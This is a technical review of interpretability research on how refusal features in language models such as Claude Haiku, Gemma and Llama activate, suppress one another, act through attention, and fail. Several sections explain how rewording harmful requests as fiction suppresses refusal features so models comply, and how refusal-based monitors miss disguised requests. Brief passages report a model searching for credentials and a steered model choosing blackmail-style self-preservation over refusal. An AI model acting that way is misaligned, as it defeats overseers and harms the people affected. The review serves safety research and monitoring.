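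Removing an upstream harm feature makes refusal less likely, because the model answers by default unless the harm circuit is activated. The knowledge circuit has the opposite default, refusal, so removing a "known answer" feature that suppresses it makes refusal more likely. The harm circuit also depends on the chat format, as the bleach and ammonia experiment showed, but the format alone doesn't trigger that circuit's refusal.

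The circuits also fail in different ways. When Haiku fails to detect that a request is harmful, its harmful-request features stay weak and it may begin to answer. When it misclassifies a question as answerable, it may give false information. Differences in how the circuits are connected could also help to explain why Joad and colleagues found that many other refusals remained after they removed the direction for safety refusals.

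The "known answer" features are not strongly active during the refusal about Batkin, and their weakness is part of the reason for the refusal. A graph of that prompt alone would make them easy to miss. The researchers saw their role by comparing it with the graph for Jordan, where the features were active. Searches that rank features by activation during a refusal would also tend to miss them.

### Evidence from newer models

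Anthropic's later publications use features to study refusal, but they contain no obvious successor to the Haiku graph. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of Anthropic's interpretability research, runs to July 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of its 2026 posts is about refusal circuits. A late 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread study of multiple-choice questions describes a refusal feature that acts through attention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating behaviour. Its contents include a study of refusals to help with AI safety research, but no section on tracing refusals of harmful requests through features.

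The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to showing a full refusal pathway. Anthropic steered a feature for unsafe and risky code while the model worked on a task in which it had been searching for credentials. Suppressing the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, but because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused.

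In some other tasks, moderately strengthening the feature made the bad action more likely, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and a negative judgment of it, and that strong activation engages a "guilt/refusal circuit". This change in behaviour is good evidence that the feature can cause refusals, as in the earlier experiments that added harmful concepts to requests in Gemma. The circuit's name is more speculative. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, but the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, and the experiment didn't trace the features between risky code and refusal.

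The same system card offers some evidence on whether fine-tuning rewires existing concepts. Anthropic tried to explain how training after pretraining had changed the model's tendency towards misaligned actions. The causal effects of individual features often changed during this training, so changes in how strongly the features fired could not fully explain the behaviour. Rewiring would produce this pattern, but the researchers found it difficult to attribute the changes to particular features, and they were not studying refusals of harmful requests.

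Connections like those in the Haiku study may help researchers choose which features to test. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify that feature and scored its ranking from 0 if the feature came first to 1 if it came last, so random guesses would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly and 0.381 when it also saw the downstream features, a modest improvement on a small set.

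One of Goel and colleagues' examples is a simulated scenario in which an AI system could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers compared several similar features related to desperation and found that strengthening one of them made the model act to preserve itself instead of refusing, while the others had no such effect. Only that feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. The comparison supports using connections to predict which features matter, but it doesn't show how Haiku 4.5 produces the refusal.

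## Can harm and refusal features act on each other through attention?

Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they leave out how features can influence each other by changing where the model attends. Researchers at Anthropic found a refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works this way. When this feature interacts with harm features on an earlier part of the prompt, the model attends less to that part and can then give a wrong answer without refusing.

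### What frozen attention hides

For some prompts, most of the explanation lies in where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this word back to the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting step, in which the model finds the name by attending to what followed "Aunt" before.

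The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended had the same problem. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, and the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt, but it didn't show how the model selected that letter. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made their graphs essentially useless. Dunefsky and colleagues also treat attention as fixed, and they acknowledge that this hides how features contribute to it.

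The gap matters for refusal because a feature could act by reducing attention to a word. The word's contribution would then shrink or disappear from the graph, and no edge would lead back to the feature responsible.

### From an attention score to pairs of features

An attention head computes two vectors for every token, a query and a key. Roughly, the query represents what the head is looking for from that position, and the key represents what the position has to offer. The head compares the query at the current position $q$ with the key at each position $k$ up to and including it:

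$$s_{qk} = \frac{(W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{qm}}}.$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced both residual-stream vectors with their dictionary features, offset and error term, then multiplied out the product:

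$$s_{qk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ and } \varepsilon.$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position. The term is proportional to each feature's activation, so it is zero if either feature is inactive. A positive term raises the attention score and a negative term lowers it. The last factor, $v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$, depends only on the weights of the model and the dictionary. The terms outside the double sum involve the offset or the error at one or both positions. In models that normalise the stream first, researchers have to replace that step with a linear approximation. Many models also make the score depend on the distance between the tokens, which this formula leaves out.

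If 100 features are active at each position, a single attention head has 10,000 feature pairs for two tokens. Researchers therefore sort the pairs by size and read the largest.

They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge in the graph. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. The share of an edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ that runs through head $h$ is then

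$$f_s\, f_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, \alpha^{h}.$$

The price is that the steps through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt at hand.

With this method, Kamath and colleagues found the missing step for the World War II question. A small group of heads carries the letter B forward. On the query side, a feature represents the need to answer a multiple-choice question. On the key side, a "correct answer" feature fires on the tokens for 1945. Together they raise the attention score, and the heads copy that answer's letter. To test this, they steered the "correct answer" feature down on one option and up on another, and the model's choice changed.

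### A wrong answer instead of a refusal

In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to these heads when a user states a harmful intention. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with such a statement. In an invented example, a user says he wants to poison a neighbour's dog, then asks whether chocolate or carrots are toxic to dogs. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when they were included.

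The model's accuracy was 48.1 percent, about what guessing would produce. If it had reliably identified the right answer and then given the other one, its accuracy would have been close to zero. The score doesn't prove that the model was guessing, but it is more consistent with the model failing to retrieve the answer than with it always reversing the answer.

The researchers checked whether the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct. They summed the activation of the "correct answer" feature over the tokens of each option. The harmful statement lowered the correct option's total, but that total was still higher than the wrong option's in about 93 percent of cases. As far as this feature can show, the model usually still represented the right answer as correct.

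The heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the correct one, so the interference had to occur in attention itself. If a later block, such as the last MLP, had reversed the heads' correct choice, the heads should still have attended more to the correct option.

That left the possibility that refusal features disrupt the heads. One such feature had strong negative interactions with features on the key side whenever the model gave the wrong answer. In a broad collection of texts, it fires where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the researchers called it "refuse and redirect". When they steered it down, accuracy rose to 93 percent. Steering it down only on the query side of some of the heads had the same effect, and the heads again attended mostly to the correct option.

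The restricted version is more convincing. A feature for refusing and redirecting could also affect the answer through MLP blocks or by promoting certain words, but this version left those routes unchanged. The researchers describe no control in which they steered other, equally active features. But general damage to the model would be unlikely to raise accuracy from 48 to 93 percent, so the lack of a control matters less here than it would if steering had made performance worse.

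### Which keys does the refusal feature act on?

The refusal feature interacted strongly with features that fire on harmful phrases, which the researchers call "harm detection" features. Its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible, although acting directly against that feature would have been the simplest explanation.

To judge the size of this interaction, the researchers compared it with the interactions between 1,000 random pairs of query and key features in one of the answer selection heads. The interaction between harm detection and "refuse and redirect" was 3.4 standard deviations below the random pairs' average. This is unusual, but they had noticed the refusal feature because of its strong negative interactions, so the figure is not an independent test. The steering results are better evidence that the interaction matters.

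In the same heads, therefore, the "correct answer" feature still raises attention to the correct option while harm features combine with the refusal feature to lower it. Under the softmax, lowering both options' scores equally would leave their relative shares of attention unchanged, so the harm features must lower the correct option's score more. In the dog example, harm features are plausibly more active on "chocolate", because that option would help the user do harm.

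In an invented example, the correct option has a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 0. When the user states a harmful intention, the refusal feature's interactions lower the correct option's score by 3.2. One identified harm feature accounts for 1.0 of this drop, and other harm features and the error term account for the remaining 2.2. The last column gives the correct option's share of the attention that the two options receive.

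| Situation | Score of correct option | Score of wrong option | Share for correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intention | 3.0 | 0 | 95% |
| Harmful intention stated | −0.2 | 0 | 45% |
| Refusal feature removed | 3.0 | 0 | 95% |
| Identified harm feature removed | 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
| Harm feature added to wrong option | −0.2 | −2.0 | 86% |

### Why lowering the harm feature was not enough

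Steering down the identified harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answers. It should have if a single pair of features caused the wrong answers, because the pair's contribution is a product and removing either feature would eliminate it. Steering the same feature up on the wrong option, so that the model represented that option as more harmful, restored accuracy to 81 percent. This intervention had to start at earlier layers and cover more of them than the one on the refusal feature.

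Goel, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may represent harm in a more distributed way than it represents "refuse and redirect". Evidence of harm may build up over many layers, and researchers may have to suppress several harm features at once to change which option gets more attention.

The formula also makes an asymmetry of this kind likely. Setting the refusal feature to zero removes every pair it belongs to, including its pairs with harm features nobody has identified, while setting one harm feature to zero removes only that feature's share, as in the fourth row of the table. However, adding one strong harm feature to the wrong option can be enough to lower that option's score.

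Part of the missing influence may come from outside the dictionary. The researchers found that error components also interact with the refusal feature, though they don't yet fully understand how. Steering the refusal feature down would weaken those interactions too, so the success of this steering is stronger evidence for the refusal feature's role than for the claim that it interacts mainly with harm detection features.

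The feature labels are also somewhat uncertain. Goel, Kauvar and Turner later compared two features that both seemed to represent the colour green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass, while suppressing the other changed only its answer about green's hexadecimal code. A feature that fires on harmful phrases may likewise have a narrower function than the label "harm detection" suggests.

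Anthropic published the study in a collection of short updates and asks readers to treat them like results shared at a lab meeting, not a mature paper. It covers one model, one question format and mostly one refusal feature.

### Withholding without refusing

In the earlier experiments, harm features made refusal features more active, which made the model decline. Here, the two features jointly change an attention score, and neither has to change the other's activation. The new score changes which information the head copies to the position where the model answers.

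The result is still a form of withholding, but neither searching for refusal phrases nor measuring the probability that the reply begins with "I" would detect it. Studies that count only refusals could therefore underestimate what refusal features do. A wrong answer could also look like ignorance when the model represents the right answer but fails to retrieve it. The model doesn't need to plan a deception, because a negative term in an attention score is enough to produce many of the errors.

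Goel, Gurnee and colleagues searched for other features that interact negatively with "refuse and redirect" in these heads and found one for users listing medical symptoms. When someone asks for a diagnosis, the model typically declines and recommends a doctor, and by default it does not attend to the symptoms. A similar pattern appeared when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. In both examples the model also redirects the user openly, so reduced attention may be a regular part of how it changes the subject. The researchers present these cases only as starting points.

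The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so later training must have produced the behaviour. But that training may have extended a mechanism the base model already had.

### Later work on attention

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the answer selection head on a broad range of text. None of the examples on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to work more generally, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and copying it when the model is about to use it. They have not surveyed the head systematically, and they describe this single general function as their best guess. If they are right, a refusal feature that disrupts this head could affect retrieval in many kinds of task.

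They also found negative interactions in a head unrelated to refusal. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The vectors for countries and their own cities are somewhat similar in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but the similarity falls to −0.47 after the head's query and key matrices are applied. So attention heads can, in general, reduce attention to a matching concept, which makes the account of the refusal feature more plausible.

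Features also affect attention in open models. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of several models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict which features would strongly affect attention in the next layer. They then ablated each one and compared the effect with that of ablating another feature of similar decoder length that fired at the same position. Such controls are much better matched than random features from the whole dictionary. In the median pair, the predicted query features changed attention at least 43 times as much as their controls, and the predicted key features at least 9 times as much. However, Liu and Deng's derivation leaves out the error term, which seemed to matter in the Haiku study, and they did not examine refusal.

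Other researchers have tried to explain attention without a feature dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\big],$$

where $q$ and $k$ are now the query and key vectors themselves. The main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head represents that property, and how much of an attention score it leaves unexplained. In small trained models, swapping the keys' values along the recovered directions moved all the attention from one token to another, while random directions had much less effect. The method could test for an interaction between harm and refusal without depending on a dictionary's features, but researchers have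 to decide in advance which property to look for.

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that the public tool Neuronpedia can build such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs use Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. For each attention node, the site lists the query and key features that contributed most. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that it attends to fewer tokens. The resulting graphs needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs to account for 90 percent of the attribution, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original.

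All of these methods still have trouble with competition between tokens. A head may attend to one token mainly because another scored low, and Luger and colleagues note that studying one pair of tokens at a time can't reveal this. In the Haiku study, the researchers knew which two options to compare, but an ordinary request has no such obvious alternatives.

Recent work on refusal mostly studies whole heads and blocks. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies heads that detect harm by comparing paired harmful and neutral prompts and measuring how much attention shifts to the words that differ. Separate "refusal heads" write refusal-related signals while the model generates its reply. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) instead attributes recognizing harm to attention and writing the refusal to MLP blocks. The Haiku result doesn't fit neatly into either account, because a refusal feature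 acts inside attention, on heads that usually retrieve answers.

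## Why do some refusal features stay silent on harmful requests?

A model sometimes answers a harmful request while the features that normally drive its refusals stay inactive. This has three possible causes. The request may contain nothing that activates the refusal feature. Other features may suppress a refusal feature that the request would otherwise activate. Or the feature may be a backup that fires only when another refusal feature fails.

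### The same silence from different causes

In an invented example, a refusal feature fires when its total input is above 1.

| Situation | Input that promotes the feature | Input that suppresses it | Total | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Nothing drives the feature | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Story features hold it down | 4.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Another refusal feature holds it down | 4.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 | No |

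The total is 0.5 whenever the feature is silent, so researchers can't use it to tell why the feature is silent. They can look at the promoting input separately to see whether anything drives the feature. To recognise a backup, they also have to know where the suppression comes from. If it comes from another refusal feature, removing that feature raises the backup's input to 4.0 and the model still refuses. Other backups might receive no input until the main feature fails.

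Attribution graphs miss all these cases because they include only active features. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) estimate that roughly 99 percent of features are inactive on any given prompt, and point out that classifiers trained on activations also miss them. Ablating a silent feature doesn't help either. Comparing two prompts can help, as it did with Haiku's "can't answer" features, which are active by default but inactive for well-known names.

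A refusal feature may stay silent on a harmful image because nothing drives it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that accept both images and text. When they paired pictures of harmful activities with a neutral request to list the steps involved, the models refused between 10 and 93 percent of the time. When the picture contained harmful text instead, every model refused more often, between 62 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers found an average of 88 neurons per model that contribute to refusals of harmful text, but at most nine that do so for images. The simplest explanation is that many pictures don't activate the neurons that respond to harmful text, although the study did not measure whether those neurons were being suppressed.

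### What rewording does to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues compared refusal features on two versions of the same request. They started with harmful requests reworded to look harmless. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B each complied with about 70 percent of these. Another language model then rewrote the requests to make the harmful purpose explicit again, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the model refused the explicit version (38 percent for Gemma and 42 percent for Llama). The table shows how much lower the features' activation was on the disguised version, as a share of their activation on the explicit one.

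| Model | Features | Drop when the model complied | Drop when it still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as far when the disguise worked. Llama's harm features hardly changed, so a weaker harm signal can't easily explain why its refusal features fell by 0.40. In Gemma, the harm features fell too, which could explain part of the fall in its refusal features. The compared prompts differ in many ways, so these results don't show which difference made the refusal features fall.

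In a second experiment, which came closer to isolating the cause, Yeo and colleagues left the harmful request unchanged and added a phrase after it, such as one that framed it as fiction. The refusal features' activation fell by 72 percent in Gemma and 35 percent in Llama. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the added phrase could not have changed the activation of the harm features on the request itself.

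The added phrase could still have reduced the activation of the refusal features on the template tokens in two ways. It could have activated features that suppress them, or it could have made the template tokens attend less to the request, which would have weakened the input from the harm features. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In one Gemma example, suppressing the harm features had less additional effect once the phrase had lowered the activation of the refusal features. The phrase may have blocked the route from the harm features to the refusal features, but there was also less refusal activation left to remove.

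### Suppression through negative edges

Swain and Dutta tried to identify the features responsible for the suppression. They studied five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. For a refusal-related feature $f$, they add up the negative edges, which lower its input, from all active features $s$:

$$\gamma_f = \sum_{s:\,w_{s\to f}<0} |w_{s \to f}|\;\bar{a}_s,$$

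where $w_{s\to f}$ is the weight of the edge and $\bar{a}_s$ is the average activation of $s$ over the prompt. The published sum also leaves out edges too weak to pass a threshold.

They then had an automated system rewrite refused requests until the model complied. The rewrites asked for the same thing but framed it differently, for example as fiction or technical documentation. The published comparison covers ten features in each of three chat models. Activation fell for 20 of the 30 features, and suppression rose for 19 of those 20. Of the ten features whose activation rose, suppression rose for only two. In the most extreme case, suppression quadrupled and activation fell by 80 percent.

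An intervention supports the view that the suppressing features cause the target features to stay silent. When Swain and Dutta amplified the suppressing features on refused requests, without changing the wording, the target features lost up to 42 percent of their activation on average and the model complied with up to 29 percent of the requests. Amplifying random active features from the same layers lowered the target features' activation by 6 percent and led the model to comply with 5 percent of the requests. This control is fairer than one drawn from the whole dictionary because the random features were active.

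A story feature that suppresses refusal features might also promote a helpful reply directly. To test this, researchers could amplify the story feature while holding the refusal features at their original values. If the model still complied, the story feature must have acted through something other than those refusal features.

Swain and Dutta ran a related test on Gemma 2 2B. They took rewritten prompts that the model had complied with and restored one feature to its activation on the original prompt. The model refused again in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8 percent), so losing any one of these features seldom explains the compliance by itself.

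The measure of suppression is also crude. It uses fixed weights that ignore attention, and it averages activations over the prompt, so a feature active on one token can count as suppressing a feature active only on another. In Gemma 2 2B, measured suppression more than tripled for all ten features tested, but only three became less active on the prompt. The activations of the other seven stayed about the same or rose, some many times over. The measure may partly reflect how long and elaborate the rewritten prompts are.

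According to Swain and Dutta, some features rose because Gemma 2 2B is a base model, which continues text instead of following instructions. Llama 3.2 1B, another of the five models, is also a base model. Because these models have no chat training, what counts as a refusal in them may be a different behaviour. Gemma often deflected or repeated the prompt. Three automatic judges agreed on 86 to 91 percent of its refusals, compared with 92 to 94 percent for the chat model Qwen3-8B.

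### A score that can be high for the wrong reason

To rank features, Swain and Dutta combine three quantities in a score they call Counterfactual Activation Potential:

$$\mathrm{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\; z_\gamma(f)\; \mathrm{SC}(f).$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is how well the residual stream aligns with the feature's encoder vector, and $z_\gamma$ is the suppression. Both are standardised across the model's confirmed features, so zero is the average and negative values are below it. $\mathrm{SC}$ is the share of refused prompts that become compliant when the feature is ablated. The score is meant to be high only when all three quantities are high.

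A high score doesn't necessarily identify the most suppressed features, because the score multiplies its terms and two negative terms give a positive product. A feature with $z_\alpha = 1.5$, $z_\gamma = 1$ and $\mathrm{SC} = 0.6$ scores 0.9. A feature with $z_\alpha = -1.5$, $z_\gamma = -1$ and the same $\mathrm{SC}$ also scores 0.9, although it has less alignment and less suppression than average. In the published rankings for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, both terms are negative for 17 of the 30 top-ranked features. These features may still be suppressed to some extent, since a negative value only means below average.

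The alignment term is also flawed because it is computed from the residual stream, which includes what the suppressing features have written to it. Strong suppression therefore lowers the term, which was meant to show how strongly the request drives the feature. In the table of invented inputs, the alignment would be 0.5 both when nothing drives the feature and when story features cancel an input of 4.0. The sum of the promoting inputs alone would be a better measure.

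The ranking also hasn't been tested on its highest-scoring features. The top four in Gemma 3 4B all have positive terms, but none of them appears in the published comparison of original and rewritten prompts. And because Swain and Dutta considered only features that fire on some refused requests, they could not have found a feature that is always suppressed. The choice of features is more stable than the score. When they repeated the analysis with another collection of harmful prompts, 33 of the 39 features confirmed in Gemma 3 4B had also appeared the first time.

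### When removing one feature changes nothing

Ablating one feature at a time can also miss features that matter when either of two features is enough to cause a refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the contributions of two refusal features add up to at least 2, and each can contribute 3. On an ordinary harmful request, both may be active, or the first may suppress the second.

| Features removed | Activations if both are normally active | Activations if the second is normally dormant | Reply |
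|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 3 | 3 and 0 | Refusal |
| First | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 | Refusal |
| Second | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | Refusal |
| Both | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Compliance |

If removing either of two features leaves the reply unchanged but removing both changes it completely, ablating each feature alone gives both zero credit. If we remove them one after the other, the one removed second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each half. The replies are the same whether or not one of the features is normally dormant. To recognise a dormant backup, researchers have to record its activation while the other feature is ablated.

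Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence of dormant features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had identified sets of dictionary features whose joint ablation turned refusals into compliance. Of these features, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Leaving the inactive features out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts on which it worked from about 600 to 372 of 861 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

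Ablating a feature that stays at zero can't affect the reply, so some of these features must have switched on when the others were ablated. The researchers call this a hydra effect. As a control, they ablated an equal number of random active features, after which Llama complied with no prompts and Gemma with five. The control shows that the choice of features matters, but not how many unrelated silent features would also switch on after such a large intervention. The count covers only harmful compliance, so some of the lost cases could be incoherent replies rather than restored refusals.

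In Llama, about 74 percent of the dormant features became active on special formatting tokens, and about 97 percent of those became active on the marker that opens every text. This marker comes before the request and can't attend to it, so a feature active there can't be reacting to a particular harm. The feature could still influence the reply, because later tokens attend to the marker. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their own study because its activations are abnormally large and, in their view, uninformative.

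The evidence from Gemma is somewhat better than that from Llama. Gemma's dormant features switched on at a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened them on the opening marker, the model began to call meditation harmful, and when they strengthened them further, it refused to discuss meditation. The same kind of test in Llama produced only a few scattered instances of the word "no". In both models, many of the feature labels concern punctuation or programming, and only some concern harm or uncertainty.

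### Is it a backup or a counterweight?

A feature that starts to help when another is removed may have been opposing it all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains much of what researchers call self-repair. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured what later components contributed, fitting the line

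$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, $\lambda = 0$ is no signal and $\lambda = -1$ is the signal for the opposite answer. $E$ is a later component's contribution to the correct answer, and $\gamma$ now stands for its slope. Suppose that $E_0 = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$. The component then contributes −1.0 at the normal signal, −0.25 at half the signal and +0.5 at no signal, so its contribution rises in equal steps as the signal falls. A true backup would stay at its resting value until the signal had fallen far enough. A researcher who tested only the normal signal and no signal could mistake this component for a backup that had just switched on.

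Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. The study selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing components may differ elsewhere.

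Dormant refusal features activate only when their input passes a threshold, so they can seem to switch on suddenly even when suppression lifts gradually. Researchers could weaken the main refusal features in small steps and record a dormant feature's input before the threshold is applied. A steady rise would suggest that the main features had been suppressing the dormant one, while a flat line followed by a jump would suggest that the dormant feature is a genuine backup. Nobody seems to have run this test on dormant refusal features.

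### Redundancy across layers

Refusal may also be redundant across layers. One informal replication of the refusal direction experiment on Llama 3.1 8B computed a separate direction for each layer. Removing every layer's direction eliminated nearly all refusals, and leaving the layer with the most effective direction untouched made no difference. That layer is therefore not a bottleneck, but the result is only weak evidence of redundancy, because the residual stream carries that layer's output to the next layer, where the experiment removes a direction that probably overlaps with it.

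An ablation can also fail because it comes too early. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removing a harm-related part of the refusal direction from an early layer of Gemma 2 9B barely affected refusals of harmful requests, but removing it from the middle of the model onwards did affect them. The model may not have computed that part of the signal yet at the early layer.

Swain and Dutta's results seem to conflict with widespread redundancy. In all five models, ablating one of their most influential features turned more than half of the tested refusals into compliance, which should rarely happen if backups can take over. Swain and Dutta suggest that redundancy depends on how specialised a feature is. Of ten features examined in Gemma 2 2B, one related to disclosing confidential information had the largest effect, and the one covering the widest range of harms had the smallest.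 Other features may overlap with a broad one but not with a narrow one. This explanation is still tentative because a language model wrote the feature descriptions by comparing replies before and after ablation, and because Gemma 2 2B is a base model.

### What this means for monitoring

A monitor that uses only refusal features can fail on the requests that the model wrongly accepts. Yeo and colleagues trained two classifiers on plainly worded requests, one using the refusal features and the other using all the raw activations. They then tested both on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered.

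| Model | Labelled harmful using refusal features | Labelled harmful using raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 97% |

Yeo and colleagues counted "harmless" as the correct label here because they wanted the classifier to follow the model's refusal signal. By that standard, the refusal features did much better than the raw activations. But for an operator trying to catch harmful requests, the raw activations are more useful, especially in Llama. The test included no harmless requests in disguise, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the raw activations would cause.

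Measures of suppression could add information beyond feature activations. Swain and Dutta trained a classifier on the three parts of their score for 50 features. On Gemma 2 2B, it separated harmless requests from harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.788, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations of the same features gave 0.657. But the model had refused all the harmful requests in this test, so the result is little evidence about requests on which the refusal features stay silent.

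A monitor therefore needs to measure harm and refusal features separately. Strong harm features combined with weak refusal features are a warning sign, whether the cause is suppression or a missing connection. This check would probably work better in Llama than in Gemma, where disguising a request also weakened the harm features.

### What it means for repair

Restoring the feature with the largest ablation effect may not be the best way to repair refusal. In Swain and Dutta's restoration test, restoring the feature with the second-largest ablation effect never brought refusal back, while restoring the one with the smallest effect did so in 30 percent of cases. These rates are imprecise because they come from roughly 20 prompts per feature, but they illustrate that a feature can be necessary for a refusal without being sufficient to produce one. If either of two features were always enough,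 as in the invented example, restoring one should have worked far more often.

Developers may have several ways to strengthen refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods of choosing which neurons to edit to make a model refuse. Across four models, the top 1 percent of neurons chosen by each method overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent for a random selection. Editing either set still produced refusals. This suggests that many different sets of neurons can support refusal, but it doesn't show which ones the unedited model uses.

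A backup feature helps only if whatever suppresses the main feature doesn't also suppress the backup. If a fictional frame suppresses both, adding more features of the same kind may help little. A repair is more likely to keep working if it weakens the suppression or restores several features together. It also needs testing on harmless fiction and technical questions, because strengthening refusal features has repeatedly made models refuse harmless requests.

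## Is refusal settled before the answer begins or during it?

A refusal feature can be inactive at one token of a conversation and active a few tokens later. Most traces of refusal end at the first token the model writes, on the assumption that the model has settled whether to refuse by then. If the outcome depends on what the model writes next, such a trace explains only the beginning of the process.

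### What a trace of one token leaves out

A model writes one token per pass. It samples a token $y_t$, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so the probability of a whole reply to a request $x$ is a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

An attribution graph covers one factor of this product. From the second factor on, a harm feature on the request can influence the next word both through attention to the request and through attention to the words already written, which the feature helped determine. Ordinary gradients can't follow the second path, because sampling picks one word and discards the other probabilities. To measure that path, researchers have to change something and generate the text again.

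Small effects can add up over many sentences of reasoning. Suppose a model writes 30 sentences before it answers, and each sentence has a 1 percent chance of committing it to a refusal. The model then refuses 26 percent of the time. If a harm signal raises the chance to 4 percent per sentence, the model refuses 71 percent of the time, although tracing any one sentence would reveal a change of only 3 percentage points.

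Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, so their first token isn't part of the reply. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that larger model's text). The vast majority began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused, so a trace back from "I" would have missed those refusals.

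### Why the template tokens matter

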